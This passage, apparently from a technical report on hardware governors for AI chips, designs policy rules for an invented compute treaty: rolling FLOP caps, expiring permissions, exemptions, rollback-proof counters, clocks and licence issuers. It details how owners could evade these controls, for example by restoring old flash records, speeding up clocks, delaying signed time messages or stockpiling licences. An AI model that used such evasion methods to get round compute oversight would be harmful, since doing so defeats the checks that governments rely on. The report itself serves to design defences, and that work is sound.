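| Exponential average, τ = 30 days, cap *B*/*W* | About 20 bytes | 2.20 × 10²¹ FLOP, 69% over | Some, such as the last 2.3 days of a second 15-day run |

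If the treaty contains only the words of Clause B, each state can choose the row that suits it and claim to comply. A state using calendar counters on its chips could do nearly twice as much work in a month as one using hourly counters. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three governors from different makers, which settle disagreements by majority vote. But if one governor used 30 daily counters, another used 31 and the third used a token bucket, they could disagree without any of them being faulty.

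*Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms for Broadband "Packet" Networks*, by telephone engineers Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990), examines how a network could check that customers kept to an agreed rate of traffic. A monitor that must react quickly and rarely raise false alarms has to allow some margin above the agreed rate. A "sophisticated and malicious end-device" could use that margin to exceed the rate constantly without detection. The paper concludes that the network and its customers should define permitted traffic by the monitoring algorithm itself, including its settings. Traffic that the algorithm accepts then complies with the agreement by definition, so there is no margin between the agreed limit and the enforced one.

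Naming the method also helps honest owners. Dittmann and colleagues wanted customers' equipment to be able to run the same calculation as the network, so that it could delay excess traffic before the network discarded it, and they pointed out that this requires a standard method. The owner of an AI chip could likewise run a copy of the governor's calculation when scheduling a training run, and would know weeks in advance whether the chip would stop.

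Their hardware comparison shows why designers who borrow a method from elsewhere should recalculate how much memory it needs. In their example, a rolling window took 20 bits of memory per customer and a leaky bucket, which works like a token bucket in reverse, took 60. But the window also needed a buffer of about 6,500 bits, which 4,096 customers shared. A governor that watches only one chip could not share the buffer this way. They also found that they could not change the window's length once the circuit was built. Negotiators who expect to revise the 30-day window should therefore ask for spare counters from the start.

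For Clause B, the hourly ring seems the best compromise. The policy language should make the author state the slice as well as the window:

`allow if window_sum(flop, 30 days, step 1 hour) + next_job <= 1.3036e21`

The constant is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP higher than the one in the clause, which is one hour's work at full speed. The governor therefore never refuses an owner who stays within 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and no chip can do more than 1.3036 × 10²¹ FLOP in any 30 days. States that want 1.3 × 10²¹ to be an absolute ceiling can keep the clause's constant, but the governor will then sometimes stop a chip up to an hour's work too early. In either case, the treaty should state that `window_sum` includes the current, unfinished hour, because a programmer who left it out would let a chip work uncounted for up to an hour.

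## Writing expiry dates and exemptions

Clause D's 90-day permission and Clause E's exemption for weather simulation each take one sentence in the agreement, but the policy writers must make several choices before a governor can apply either clause.

### Ending by date or by use

The simplest version of Clause D gives an end date:

`allow if now <= 2030-03-31`

Here `now` is the governor's clock reading, and the date is a constant that both states have signed. The rule itself is therefore stateless, although the clock has to keep the right time through power cuts. To renew the permission, the states sign a later date. An owner normally gains nothing by reinstalling an old file, because its date is earlier, but it can help if the states have shortened the term. For example, a 90-day permission signed in January outlasts a 30-day one signed in February.

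"After 90 days" could also mean that the file gives only a duration and the governor starts counting on installation. The governor must then record the installation date. Worse, an owner could hold a renewal for a year before installing it and still get the full 90 days.

The permission could instead end after a set amount of use. The governor would then need a counter but no clock. At 1.7 billion clock cycles per second, 90 days is 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage, much like stockpiling licences, and suggest requiring usage reports. A date suits Clause D better because the clause exists to let the states stop the chips.

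The term of a licence also determines how quickly new rules take effect. Petrie and Aarne would have each licence name the oldest version of the rules that a chip may run, so an owner could ignore a new version only until the current licence ends. Aarne and Petrie suggest terms of about a month for the first governors and longer terms later. The short terms would let the states correct faults quickly.

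### What happens on the last day

The governor can halt the chip, slow it down or switch to a simpler set of rules. Slowing the chip is gentler than halting it, but the chip keeps computing. At 1% of full speed, 100,000 expired chips would together do 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days.

A halt in the middle of a job destroys all work since the last save. Letting running jobs finish would avoid this, but an owner could then start a job on day 89 of a 90-day permission that never ends. A fixed grace period of perhaps an hour, during which the chip may send data to storage but not start new work, would limit both the lost work and the use past expiry. All the chips in a training run should also have the same end date. If the permissions of 10,000 chips ended at evenly spaced times over 90 days, one would lapse about every 13 minutes, and each lapse might interrupt the whole run.

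Under Clause D, the permission lapses unless the chip receives a renewal. Negotiators might prefer a permission that continues unless a state objects, but the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the objection. Petrie and colleagues conclude that refusing to renew is the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely.

As with firmware updates, each state therefore has power over the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approving states, such as a majority, extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. With only two states, an extension must require either one signature or both. If one is enough, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in some of its own data centres, where the chips can't detect that newer rules exist. If both are required, a state that has learned to bypass its own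 governors can shut down its rival's chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a governor that numbers everything it signs. This might prevent secret extensions, but they leave the details to further research. They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development with global consequences should have the consent of every major power.

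### Falling back to a baseline

A refusal to renew does less harm if the chips can still do something useful. The later FlexHEG reports develop the 2024 proposal's minimal policy into a baseline ruleset, which a chip falls back to when its licence or current rules expire. The designers compare it to a bill of rights because it permanently guarantees some forms of computation. Petrie and colleagues would allow small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside, and specific workloads that the authorities have signed as safe. Most chips used for inference might then run on the baseline all the time, and only developers would need licences.

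A baseline for the invented agreement could consist entirely of caps:

```
allow if connected_chips <= 16
     and flop_per_second <= 5e14
     and outside_bandwidth <= 125 kB/s
```

This needs no record of past use, so it would work even on a governor that had lost its records. Sixteen chips at that speed would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The speed cap is half the chip's maximum, which keeps each chip just below Clause B's limit. Without the cap, an owner whose work fitted on 16 chips could do twice as much by letting the permission lapse.

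The main objection to an irrevocable baseline is that nobody can force an owner to update it. Suppose the meter has the fault described earlier, in which a ten-digit binary counter shows a group of 1,024 chips as zero. The states can sign a correction, but an owner who wants a large group will refuse it and let the permission lapse. The chip then returns to the faulty baseline, where the group passes the first test forever. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any fallback, since the states could patch it only with the users' cooperation. They add that the baseline's level is hard to choose. A generous baseline leaves little to govern, and a very strict one is hardly better for the owner than a halt.

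Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early governors, but think designers could perhaps add one later. Giving the baseline its own end date, some years away, would limit how long a fault could last but would bring back the veto on that date, so it is a compromise between the two dangers.

### Commitments that expire

Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks a chip into a set of rules for a fixed time. Not even the owner can cancel the commitment early, and the chip can prove to others that the commitment exists. Two states could exchange such commitments without setting up a joint body to write rules. To avoid a gap, each would promise to renew well before the end. If the commitments last 90 days and renewal is due on day 60, a state that sees no renewal by then has 30 days' warning before the other state's commitment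 expires.

The promise to make matching commitments is hard to enforce on the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose that the states take turns committing part of their chips, so that neither risks everything in one step.

If no new message arrives, a restriction ends under a binding commitment, whereas a permission ends under Clause D. An owner who wants to cheat therefore gains from a fast clock under a binding commitment and from a slow one under Clause D. A policy with both kinds of expiry needs a clock that the owner can't move in either direction.

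### A precedent on mobile phones

Phone makers faced similar questions more than 20 years ago. The Open Mobile Alliance (OMA), an industry group, published a standard for digital rights management (DRM), which lets a seller control how a customer uses a song, game or video. The permission is a file in a rights expression language, and a trusted program on the phone applies it. Iannella (2012), in *Review of the OMA DRM V2 ODRL Profile*, lists the constraints in each version of the standard. Those concerned with time or amount of use are shown here with invented examples:

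| Constraint | Version | Example | What the phone must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datetime | 1.0 | Play until 31 March | Nothing, but it needs a clock |
| Count | 1.0 | Play ten times | Number of plays |
| Interval | 1.0 | Play for 30 days from the first play | Date of the first play |
| Timed count | 2.0 | Play ten times, ignoring plays under 20 seconds | Number of plays |
| Accumulated | 2.0 | Play for ten hours in total | Time played |

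The industry already distinguished rights that require memory from those that don't. In a commentary reproduced by Cover Pages (2004), an online reference on document standards, the analyst Bill Rosenblatt cites "play N times" as a stateful right. He presents such rights as new in version 2.0, although Iannella's list includes the count in version 1.0.

"Count" did not specify how long a song had to play before it used up one of the plays, so the second version added a "timed count", with a delay before the phone reduced the count. A treaty permission that ends after a number of training runs would need a similar definition of when a run has begun.

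The April 2004 draft of the language, which Cover Pages quotes, required a phone to grant a permission only if all its constraints held. If the phone couldn't interpret or enforce a constraint, it had to refuse the permission, but an empty constraint meant unlimited access. A governor should also refuse work when it can't interpret a limit, and ignore any exemption it can't interpret. But a policy language for chips should reject empty conditions, because an exemption with a missing condition could exempt everything.

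On Symbian phones, according to Symbian's *DRM agent*, the trusted program checked the permission before passing the content to the media player, and content with expired rights became unusable. The draft language took up 42 pages, and OMTP's *Mobile Content Security Requirements for OMA DRM V2 Enabled Terminals* (2008), an industry document on securing the phones, takes up 58. A state that resets a counter on its AI chips breaks a treaty, which is more serious than a phone owner getting a few free plays of a song.

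### The exemption needs its own record

Suppose two chips have each used up Clause B's limit on ordinary work. The first has also done 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of certified weather simulation in the past 30 days, the most that Clause E exempts, and the second has done none. Clause B's record is the same for both, but only the second chip may run another simulation. The governor therefore needs a second rolling count for exempt work, which takes another 8.7 kB with hourly counters. If it lost that count, the owner would get the whole exemption again.

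With Clause B's extra hour left out for simplicity, the two clauses together might look like this:

```
weather = window_sum(flop if certified_weather, 30 days, step 1 hour)
other   = window_sum(flop if not certified_weather, 30 days, step 1 hour)

allow if other + max(0, weather - 2e20) <= 1.3e21
```

Both sums include the job that is waiting to run. Without the `max`, a chip that had done no weather simulation would have 2 × 10²⁰ subtracted from its total, and could do that much extra training instead.

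### One log, two verdicts

This policy already settles a question that the wording of Clause E leaves open. Suppose a chip's records show the following:

| Day | Work | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Training a model | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 15–17 | Certified weather simulation | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | Request for more weather simulation | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The new job would bring the weather total to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ above the exempt amount.

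One state reads "up to" as an allowance, like the tax-free part of an income, so only the excess counts toward Clause B. The total is 1.2 × 10²¹ + 5 × 10¹⁹ = 1.25 × 10²¹, so the governor allows the job.

The other state reads it as a condition. A chip qualifies for the exemption only while its weather simulation stays within 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Above that, all of the simulation's compute counts toward the total, which is then 1.2 × 10²¹ + 2.5 × 10²⁰ = 1.45 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the governor refuses the job.

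Negotiators could easily miss the difference, because under both readings a chip can do at most 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. The allowance is probably the better choice, because under the other reading a tiny excess can add 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of earlier work to Clause B's total. An owner could then lose days of training time through a small planning mistake.

The allowance still leaves open whether a job can become exempt after it has run. When the oldest weather simulation leaves the 30-day window, part of the exemption becomes free again, and the policy above automatically moves some of the excess out of Clause B's total. A governor that fixed each job's label, exempt or counted, when the job ran would be slightly stricter.

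### Certifying the work and recognising it

If each state can certify its own programs, it can label any program a weather simulation. On 10,000 chips, the exemption allows 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP every 30 days, twice the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves such permissions could undermine the common rules. Requiring both states to sign prevents this, but lets each obstruct the other's weather forecasts. Petrie and colleagues also consider irrevocable approval of AI models risky, because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. A program's certificate should therefore expire too, though probably after a longer term than the chip's own permission.

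The governor must then recognise the certified program. A certificate can contain the program's hash, which the governor compares with the hash of what the owner loads onto the chip. Every bug fix changes the hash, so it requires a new certificate. The governor can't use the simpler method of measuring power draw because, as Ansari points out, power draw doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Inspectors also have to check that the program can only simulate weather, since a program that accepts other code as input could disguise a training run. Many weather forecasts now come from neural networks, so the agreement must specify whether training such a network is exempt.

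### Which rule wins

The lines of policy in the invented agreement all begin with `allow if`, so the language needs a rule for when one line allows a job and another doesn't. If a single line were enough, a group of 5,000 chips could violate Clause A as long as each chip stayed within Clause B. The language should therefore require every line to allow the job, as the OMA draft did with constraints.

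Under that rule, an exemption can't have its own line, because `allow if certified_weather` would ban everything except weather simulation. The exemption has to go inside the limit it changes. In the policy above, it affects only the count for Clause B, so exempt work still has to stay within the connection limit in Clause A and stop when the permission in Clause D lapses. If a simulation's output is used to train a model, the computation that produced it still counts toward Clause C. States that want weather forecasts to continue after a lapse have to write that into Clause D or the baseline.

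A job can also qualify under two exemptions. Suppose the states add an exemption for public agencies, the chip has used up Clause B's limit, and each exemption has room for one more job. An agency requests a flood forecast, which qualifies under both. If the governor counts the forecast against the weather exemption, it must refuse a private company's weather simulation an hour later, and if it counts the forecast against the agency exemption, it must refuse the agency's next job, a plan for hospital beds. A stricter agreement that counted flood forecasts only as agency work would have allowed the private simulation.

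*Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (Barth and Mitchell, 2006) proved that this problem is unavoidable for the music licences then in use. Any method that decides as requests arrive will allow some actions under one licence and refuse them under a more flexible one. Even when the whole sequence of actions is known in advance, checking it against a licence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

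### How exemptions multiply the cases

With one exemption, a job either qualifies or doesn't, so inspectors have two cases to check. A second, independent exemption doubles that to four, and *n* exemptions give up to 2ⁿ. Computers can test a million cases quickly, but people have to decide the right verdict for each. At ten minutes per case, ten exemptions would take 171 hours and 20 would take nearly 20 years of nonstop work. If each exemption also has an allowance that can run out, each has three possibilities, which gives up to 3ⁿ cases.

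The number of exemptions tends to grow during an agreement, because every industry has a reason to ask for one. One of Aarne and Petrie's scenarios starts with a ban on all work above a moderate amount of computation and adds exceptions for particular kinds of work over time.

A policy language can prevent most of this growth by letting each job claim only one exemption, which the owner names when submitting it:

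| Exemptions | Cases if a job can have any combination | Cases if a job can claim only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

The governor then has to check only whether the job qualifies for the exemption named. The owner, rather than the governor, chooses the allowance for a job such as the flood forecast and is responsible if the choice is wrong. The OMA draft similarly restricted combinations by letting one rights file inherit terms from another but not through a chain of several. Each exemption with an allowance like Clause E's still needs its own 8.7 kB of counters, so 20 of them need about 173 kB, all of which the governor has to protect from the chip's owner.

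## Deciding where the memory is kept

The counters for Clauses B and E are useless if the chip's owner can reset them to earlier values. Matetic's (2017) slides on the *ROTE* security system describe two basic defences. A machine can keep the record in its own non-volatile memory, which holds data without power, or a separate trusted server can keep it. For an AI chip, the server would belong to the issuer, the treaty body that signs the chip's licences.

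### Why ordinary flash is not enough

Flash memory is non-volatile, but an owner with physical access can usually write to it. The governor can sign its record so that the owner can't alter it, but the owner can still copy the whole record and restore that copy later.

Suppose an owner copies the flash on 1 May, when the record shows no recent use, and runs the chip at full speed for 15 days. The owner then switches the chip off and restores the copy. The copy's signature is valid because the governor made it, so the chip starts again with an empty record. By repeating this every 15 days, the owner could run the chip at full speed all year. Petrie points out the same weakness in a signed list of used licences.

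A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that other programs can't read or alter, doesn't solve the problem. Chockler and Gotsman note that an enclave protects a program only while the program is running. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace the stored data with an older version undetected. The governor therefore needs at least a little memory that nobody can return to an earlier state.

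### Fuses and one-way counters

A fuse is a tiny link on the chip that the chip can burn through but never restore. Some chips use fuses to record the oldest firmware version they may run. Petrie suggests using the spare fuses to record licences, with the chip burning one for each licence it accepts.

A hundred fuses can count only to 100. Ordinary binary counting would reach much higher numbers, but it has to turn ones back into zeros (as when 01 becomes 10), and a burnt fuse can't be reset. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits, but could not tell from Nvidia's public documents how much free secure memory the H100 has.

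Each of Petrie's example licences lasts 6.8 days, so 100 fuses would last about 1.9 years, and 30 spare fuses would last under seven months. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of around three years, so 100 fuses would be enough only if each licence lasted about 11 days.

Restarts also use up fuses, because a chip that loses its remaining allowance at power-off needs a new licence to start again. A chip that restarted every day would use up 100 fuses in 100 days. In a brief power cut, 10,000 chips would lose an average of half a licence each, or about 93 years of one chip's work in total.

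A monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, may have far more room. Microchip's *Counter Command* describes one that counts to 10,000, enough for 186 years of Petrie's licences. It never loses a count in a power cut, though it may sometimes advance by more than one. This is the right way for a licence counter to fail, because the owner may lose a licence but can't gain one. A designer can also attach the counter to a cryptographic key, so that the key stops working when the counter reaches its maximum.

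Other monotonic counters are easier to reset. Intel warns that one of its own loses its count after a factory reset. Removing the coin battery has the same effect unless the counter has extra protection, and the program that uses the counter can also reset it to zero. Inspectors therefore have to find out what can reset a counter, even one that is called monotonic.

### Saving a large record through a power cut

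The hourly counters for Clause B take up 8.7 kB, which may be more than the protected memory can hold. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) reports that the specification for the TPM, a security chip found in many computers, requires only 1,280 bytes of protected memory, some of which other functions already use. That memory wears out after about 100,000 writes, so it would last less than 28 hours if written to every second. *CRISP* (2024) prefers the protected counter in eMMC, a common type of built-in flash storage, because it lasts much longer and responds faster than the alternatives the paper compares.

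A designer can get around the shortage of space by keeping the full record in ordinary flash and numbering each copy. Only the latest number has to go in the monotonic counter. If the owner restores copy 41 when the counter is at 57, the governor rejects it.

But the power might fail after the counter has moved to 58 and before copy 58 has reached the flash. The newest copy is then number 57, which the governor will always reject. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the protected program can't tell such a crash from an attack. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, which leaves the program unable to continue, from rollback resistance, which also recovers the lost data. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens likewise require a program either to recover from its last stored state or to stop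 if it detects tampering. Detection alone would be very expensive for an owner with thousands of chips and an occasional power cut.

Parno and colleagues solve the problem by keeping a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program may repeat its last request but may not replace it with a different one, so an attacker gains nothing by causing the crash. A version with backup power writes to protected memory only twice per start-up. They estimate that the memory would then last more than 136 years, which implies about one start-up a day.

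A governor could use a simpler method, because it can charge for work in advance:

1. It adds an hour of full-speed work to the record and writes the new copy to flash, next to the old one.
2. It puts the hash of the new copy in protected memory, replacing the old hash.
3. It lets the chip work for an hour, then corrects the entry if the chip did less than it paid for.

After a restart, the governor accepts only the copy that matches the hash. If the power fails before the second step is complete, the old copy still matches, and the chip hasn't started the new work. If it fails after that, the new copy matches and the owner loses at most an hour's allowance, or 0.28% of Clause B's limit. To survive a power cut during the second step, the protected memory needs room for two hashes and one bit that marks the current one. At one update an hour, 100,000 writes last more than 11 years.

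The governor also needs a rule for a missing or damaged record. The safest rule is to assume that the chip has used its whole allowance. Under Clause B, the owner then waits at most 30 days for a full allowance, but under a cumulative budget the owner permanently loses any unused allowance unless the states sign a replacement record.

These methods all depend on the protected memory. Parno and colleagues assume that the attacker can't carry out sophisticated hardware attacks, such as physically reading the memory, but rival states can. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting ordinary flash inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, so that an attacker can't corrupt a write with a voltage glitch. Petrie is less worried about attacks that need delicate work on each chip, because they are hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

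Chips could also store each other's records. In *ROTE*, which Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) built for Intel processors, several machines help each other detect rollback, and an attacker can succeed only by resetting all of them. This would work well for a bank that fears a break-in on one server, but it is much weaker against an owner who has every chip in the building, unless some of the machines are located in the other state. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that *ROTE*'s protection is considered less robust than a hardware counter, and *CRISP* adds that *ROTE*'s complexity has discouraged adoption.

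### Repaired and replaced chips

A monotonic counter normally works only for the machine that contains it. This is good for security, but when a chip fails, its record is lost. If the replacement starts with an empty record, an owner can get a new budget by breaking a chip.

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a way to carry a count to another machine. The new machine's counter starts at zero, and the program adds the old value to it as an offset. If the old chip performed 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one performs 10²⁰, the total is 7 × 10²⁰. The transfer stops if the offset doesn't load correctly.

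A failed chip can't send its count, so the states could sign a starting value for its replacement, based on the last total the old chip reported plus the most it could have done since. They would also need to take the old chip away, or the owner might revive it and have two chips working from one record.

Repairs create another loophole if the governor is a separate part, such as a network card. Once a server's card reached the limit, the owner could replace it with one whose record was empty. O'Gara and colleagues describe component pairing, in which parts check each other's identities and do not work in a new combination. If pairing were used, the states would have to approve each replacement.

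An owner can still buy extra chips and rotate them. Clause B limits each chip, so two chips used alternately can keep one server slot busy all month without violating the clause. To limit the slot or the data centre, an agreement has to attach the record to the slot or data centre instead of the chip.

### Telling the time

The governor must detect when old work leaves the 30-day window to apply Clause B, and when 90 days have passed to apply Clause D. Petrie and Aarne therefore include accurate timekeeping among their design requirements.

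A battery-backed clock keeps time while the chip is off. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could change the clock's speed by altering the temperature or interfering with the power supply. If the clock ran 10% fast, the window would shrink to about 27 real days, and in the long run the chip could do 10% more work than Clause B allows. They suggest continuously correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and having the chip delete its keys if the sensors give abnormal readings. To protect the battery, they suggest using two, with one outside the enclosure and a smaller one inside. If somebody removes the outer battery, the inner one triggers a response after a delay long enough for normal maintenance.

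The governor could also get the time from outside. Parno and colleagues would supply it as an input, signed by a trusted source if necessary. But a signature shows only that the source sent the message, and the owner can delay it. Suppose the two states publish a signed date every day, and an owner withholds these dates for ten days. The owner runs the chip on day 10, while the governor's date is still day 0, and then delivers the withheld dates. The governor will drop that work from the window on day 30, when it is only 20 days old.

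A fresh random number in each request prevents this. The source signs the number together with the time, so the reply must be later than the request. The governor then dates all work since its last request to the time in the reply. That date may be slightly too late, which keeps the work in the window a little longer than it should be, but it can't be too early. If the source stops replying, old work never leaves the window, and the chip eventually stops.

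The simplest option is a counter of clock cycles, which needs neither a battery nor messages. The counter stops while the chip is off. This makes it too strict for Clause B, because if an owner runs the chip for 15 days and then switches it off for 15, none of the work has left the window. It is too lenient for Clause D, because chips don't use up their time while they are off. If the states refused to renew, 5,000 chips kept off since the last renewal would still have 90 days of use left.

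### Letting an issuer keep the totals

If the issuer keeps the totals, the chip needs only a small allowance in working memory, which may disappear when the power goes off. Petrie suggests this for chips without secure non-volatile memory. Renewal works as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and puts it in a request with its own ID.
2. The issuer looks up that chip's total and decides whether it may have another allowance.
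3. If so, the issuer adds the allowance to the total and signs a licence containing the chip's ID and the random number.
4. The chip checks the signature and both values, then starts work.

The chip rejects an old licence because it contains the wrong number. The chip therefore doesn't need a list of used licences, or any fuses to record them. It still needs permanent storage for its ID and the issuer's public key, but these never change, so there is nothing to roll back. The main new risk is that an owner could make the random number generator repeat an earlier number, and the chip would then accept the old licence containing that number.

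Fresh random requests also stop an owner from stockpiling licences, because each licence fits only the number that the chip is holding at the time. Under Petrie's original format, an owner with ten unused licences could run a chip for 68 days after the issuer stopped signing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie would make the chip prove that it had used its old licences before it could get more, and O'Gara and colleagues would use a clock to enforce a last date for activating each licence.

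Each licence can also specify the oldest policy version the chip may run, which helps if a release has a flaw. Petrie notes that a chip relying only on its own version counter can keep using the flawed release indefinitely if its owner never installs the correction. A chip that needs licences stops when its current licence expires, unless the flaw is in the licence check itself.

Issuers can also consider evidence that no chip could judge. Petrie and Aarne suggest granting new licences only if auditors have received proof that the chips followed the rules. People, rather than a governor, could then decide whether ten rounds of training count as one run under Clause C.

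### How long a licence should last

If the issuer stops signing, the chips continue until their licences run out. This lag is short if licences are short, but chips then need the issuer more often. If the chip also records its licences in fuses, short licences use those up quickly:

| Licence length | How long 100 fuses last | Requests from a million chips | Work 10,000 chips can do at full speed before they stop |
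|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | 278 per second | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1 day | 100 days | 12 per second | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6.8 days | 1.9 years | 1.7 per second | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 days | 8.2 years | 1 every 2.6 seconds | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 25 years | 1 every 8 seconds | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Fuses give the designer a reason to make licences long, but short licences let the issuer stop chips sooner. If licences lasted longer than 11.6 days, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after the issuer had decided to stop them. Random requests remove this conflict because they don't use fuses.

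A modern server can easily handle this many requests, but sending them may be a problem for the owner. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers want to keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks. Petrie would let owners of chips in such computers apply by email or through a website, which is practical once a month but hardly once an hour for 10,000 chips.

### Clause B as a series of licences

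Clause B allows 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in any 30 days, or just over 15 days at full speed. The issuer could therefore apply it by signing one-day licences and counting them:

`issue if licences_issued(chip, 31 days) < 15`

The period is 31 days because a licence issued just before a 30-day window begins can still allow work inside it. Any 30-day window then contains work from at most 15 licences, and 15 days at full speed is 1.296 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly below the limit.

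The policy on the chip no longer mentions 30 days or FLOP:

```
on request:   number = fresh_random()
              new_end = cycle_count + 146880000000000

accept licence if licence.chip == this_chip
              and licence.number == number
              and policy_version >= licence.min_version
              and valid_signature(licence)

on accept:    end = new_end

allow if cycle_count < end
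```

The large constant is the number of cycles in one day at 1.7 billion per second. The day starts when the chip sends the request, so the owner can't extend it by delivering the licence late. Presenting the same licence again sets the same end point, so it adds no time. When the power goes off, the chip loses the stored values `number`, `new_end` and `end`, and must ask for a new licence. The scheme also requires that the owner can't slow down the clock that the governor counts, because a slower clock would make the licence last longer than a day.

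The owner loses some lawful work under this version of the clause. A chip that works for 15 days must wait to start again until the 31st day after its first licence, instead of the 30th. In the long run, it gets about 96.5% of what Clause B permits. The owner also loses up to a day's allowance with each power cut, compared with an hour when the governor keeps its own record.

The loss is much greater for a chip that runs all month at half speed, perhaps answering customers' questions. It does 1.296 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, which Clause B allows. But it needs a licence every day and gets only 15 in 31 days, so it can do only about half of that work. The issuer could instead count the FLOP the chip used and return the rest. The chip would then need a secure FLOP meter and have to send the issuer a signed reading with each request.

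### Weighing the chip against the issuer

Moving the record to the issuer takes most of the difficult parts off the chip. Some of the savings depend on the form of licence, and the table assumes the daily ones above:

| | Record on the chip | Record with the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-volatile memory that changes with use | Protected hash, plus 8.7 kB in flash | None |
| Time | Clock or signed time messages | Cycle counter |
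| Other parts | Code to recover from a power cut | Random number generator |
| After a restart | The chip continues alone | The chip waits for a licence |
| When a chip fails | The states sign a record for the new one | The issuer moves the total to a new ID |

The issuer's own record needs only 60 bytes per chip for fifteen four-byte dates, or 60 MB for a million chips. But it needs protection against rollback too, because restoring last month's backup would give every chip its old allowance back. *Trust Management as a Service* describes a server that protects other programs' records against rollback and uses a hardware counter to protect its own. A simpler option for two rival states is for each to keep a copy of the record and compare it with the other's.

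The issuer's signing key is also the most valuable target in the system. Anyone who stole it could license every chip in the world, whereas an attacker who tampers with protected memory has to do it chip by chip. That is another reason for both states to sign each licence, since one stolen key would then not be enough. However, a flaw in the design of the protected memory could let the same attack work on every chip.

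The drawback of a simpler chip is that the issuer learns when each chip is in use. If 10,000 chips in one data centre start requesting licences on the same morning and stop together three weeks later, the other state can probably guess that a large training run has taken place. O'Gara and colleagues worry that such leaks, or even the fear of them, could make developers race harder. They also cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design with a built-in way to listen to private calls, which never became widely used, partly because of privacy concerns. An owner could hide the pattern by requesting licences for idle chips, but under Clause B that would use up their allowance.

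The issuer can also stop a chip by withholding its next licence. Clause D already gives each state this power, but a newly renewed permission lasts 90 days, which gives the states time to negotiate. With daily licences, every chip in the country would stop within a day. An attack on the issuer's servers or a cut cable would have the same effect.

Longer licences would give the owner more warning but would waste more of the allowance. With ten-day licences, the issuer would have to spread Clause B's limit over 40 days instead of 31, and the owner would lose a quarter of the work the clause allows. A state that is more concerned about a sudden shutdown than about an extra 8.7 kB of counters has good reason to keep the record for Clause B on the chip.

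## Estimating how much rival states must inspect

If the issuer keeps the record for Clause B, the chip needs no protected memory for that clause, but it does need a random number generator. Whether this is better depends on how much inspection each part requires. A designer can estimate this by listing each part of the trusted code base once, along with the clauses that use it.

Every clause in the invented agreement needs the same five parts: a signature check, a protected store for the policy's version number, an interpreter that turns the policy into comparisons, a comparator, and a circuit that halts the chip or holds back traffic. The other parts vary by clause. The table assumes that each chip keeps its own records and that Clause C uses the FlexHEG log, with auditors vouching for outside data.

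| Part | Clauses that use it |
|---|---|
| Connection meter | A, C |
| FLOP meter | B, C, E |
| Clock | B, D, E |
| Protected memory that the governor rewrites every hour | B, E |
| Code to recover from a power cut | B, E |
| Ring of hourly counters | B, E |
| Code to recognise certified programs | E |
| Random number generator, for session IDs | C |
| Encrypted messages between governors | C |
| Code to merge logs | C |
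| Checks on data from outside | C |

The order in which the states add the clauses determines what each one costs:

| Clause | Parts needed if it were the only clause | New parts if added in this order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 11 |

Clause B adds a lot to inspect because it is the first stateful rule, so it brings in the clock, the rewritable memory and the recovery code. With those in place, Clause D needs only one more comparison. Clause C adds four parts even when added last, because no other clause requires governors to exchange messages.

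However, a shared part may have to meet a higher standard. A simple cycle counter would be safe for Clause B but not for Clause D, so a clock shared by both would have to be better. A faulty clock would also break three clauses at once.

### The size of a small governor

The parts differ greatly in size. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the most detailed figures for a small governor. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of security blocks across an AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data. It uses random numbers to request licences, as in the issuer scheme described earlier. Each licence adds to a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on and drops by one with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls.

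To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

The signature check takes about 9,000 gates and the random number generator fewer than 100. Petrie estimates that the whole block, at four transistors per gate, would take under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The signature check makes up roughly nine-tenths of each block, and even a stateless cap needs one if the rival states want to be able to change the cap.

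The counter that makes a rule stateful needs less than a fifth as many gates as the signature check. For a 96-bit running total, the storage, adder and comparator each take five or six gates per bit, or about 1,600 gates altogether. This doesn't include the protected memory that preserves the total through a power cut.

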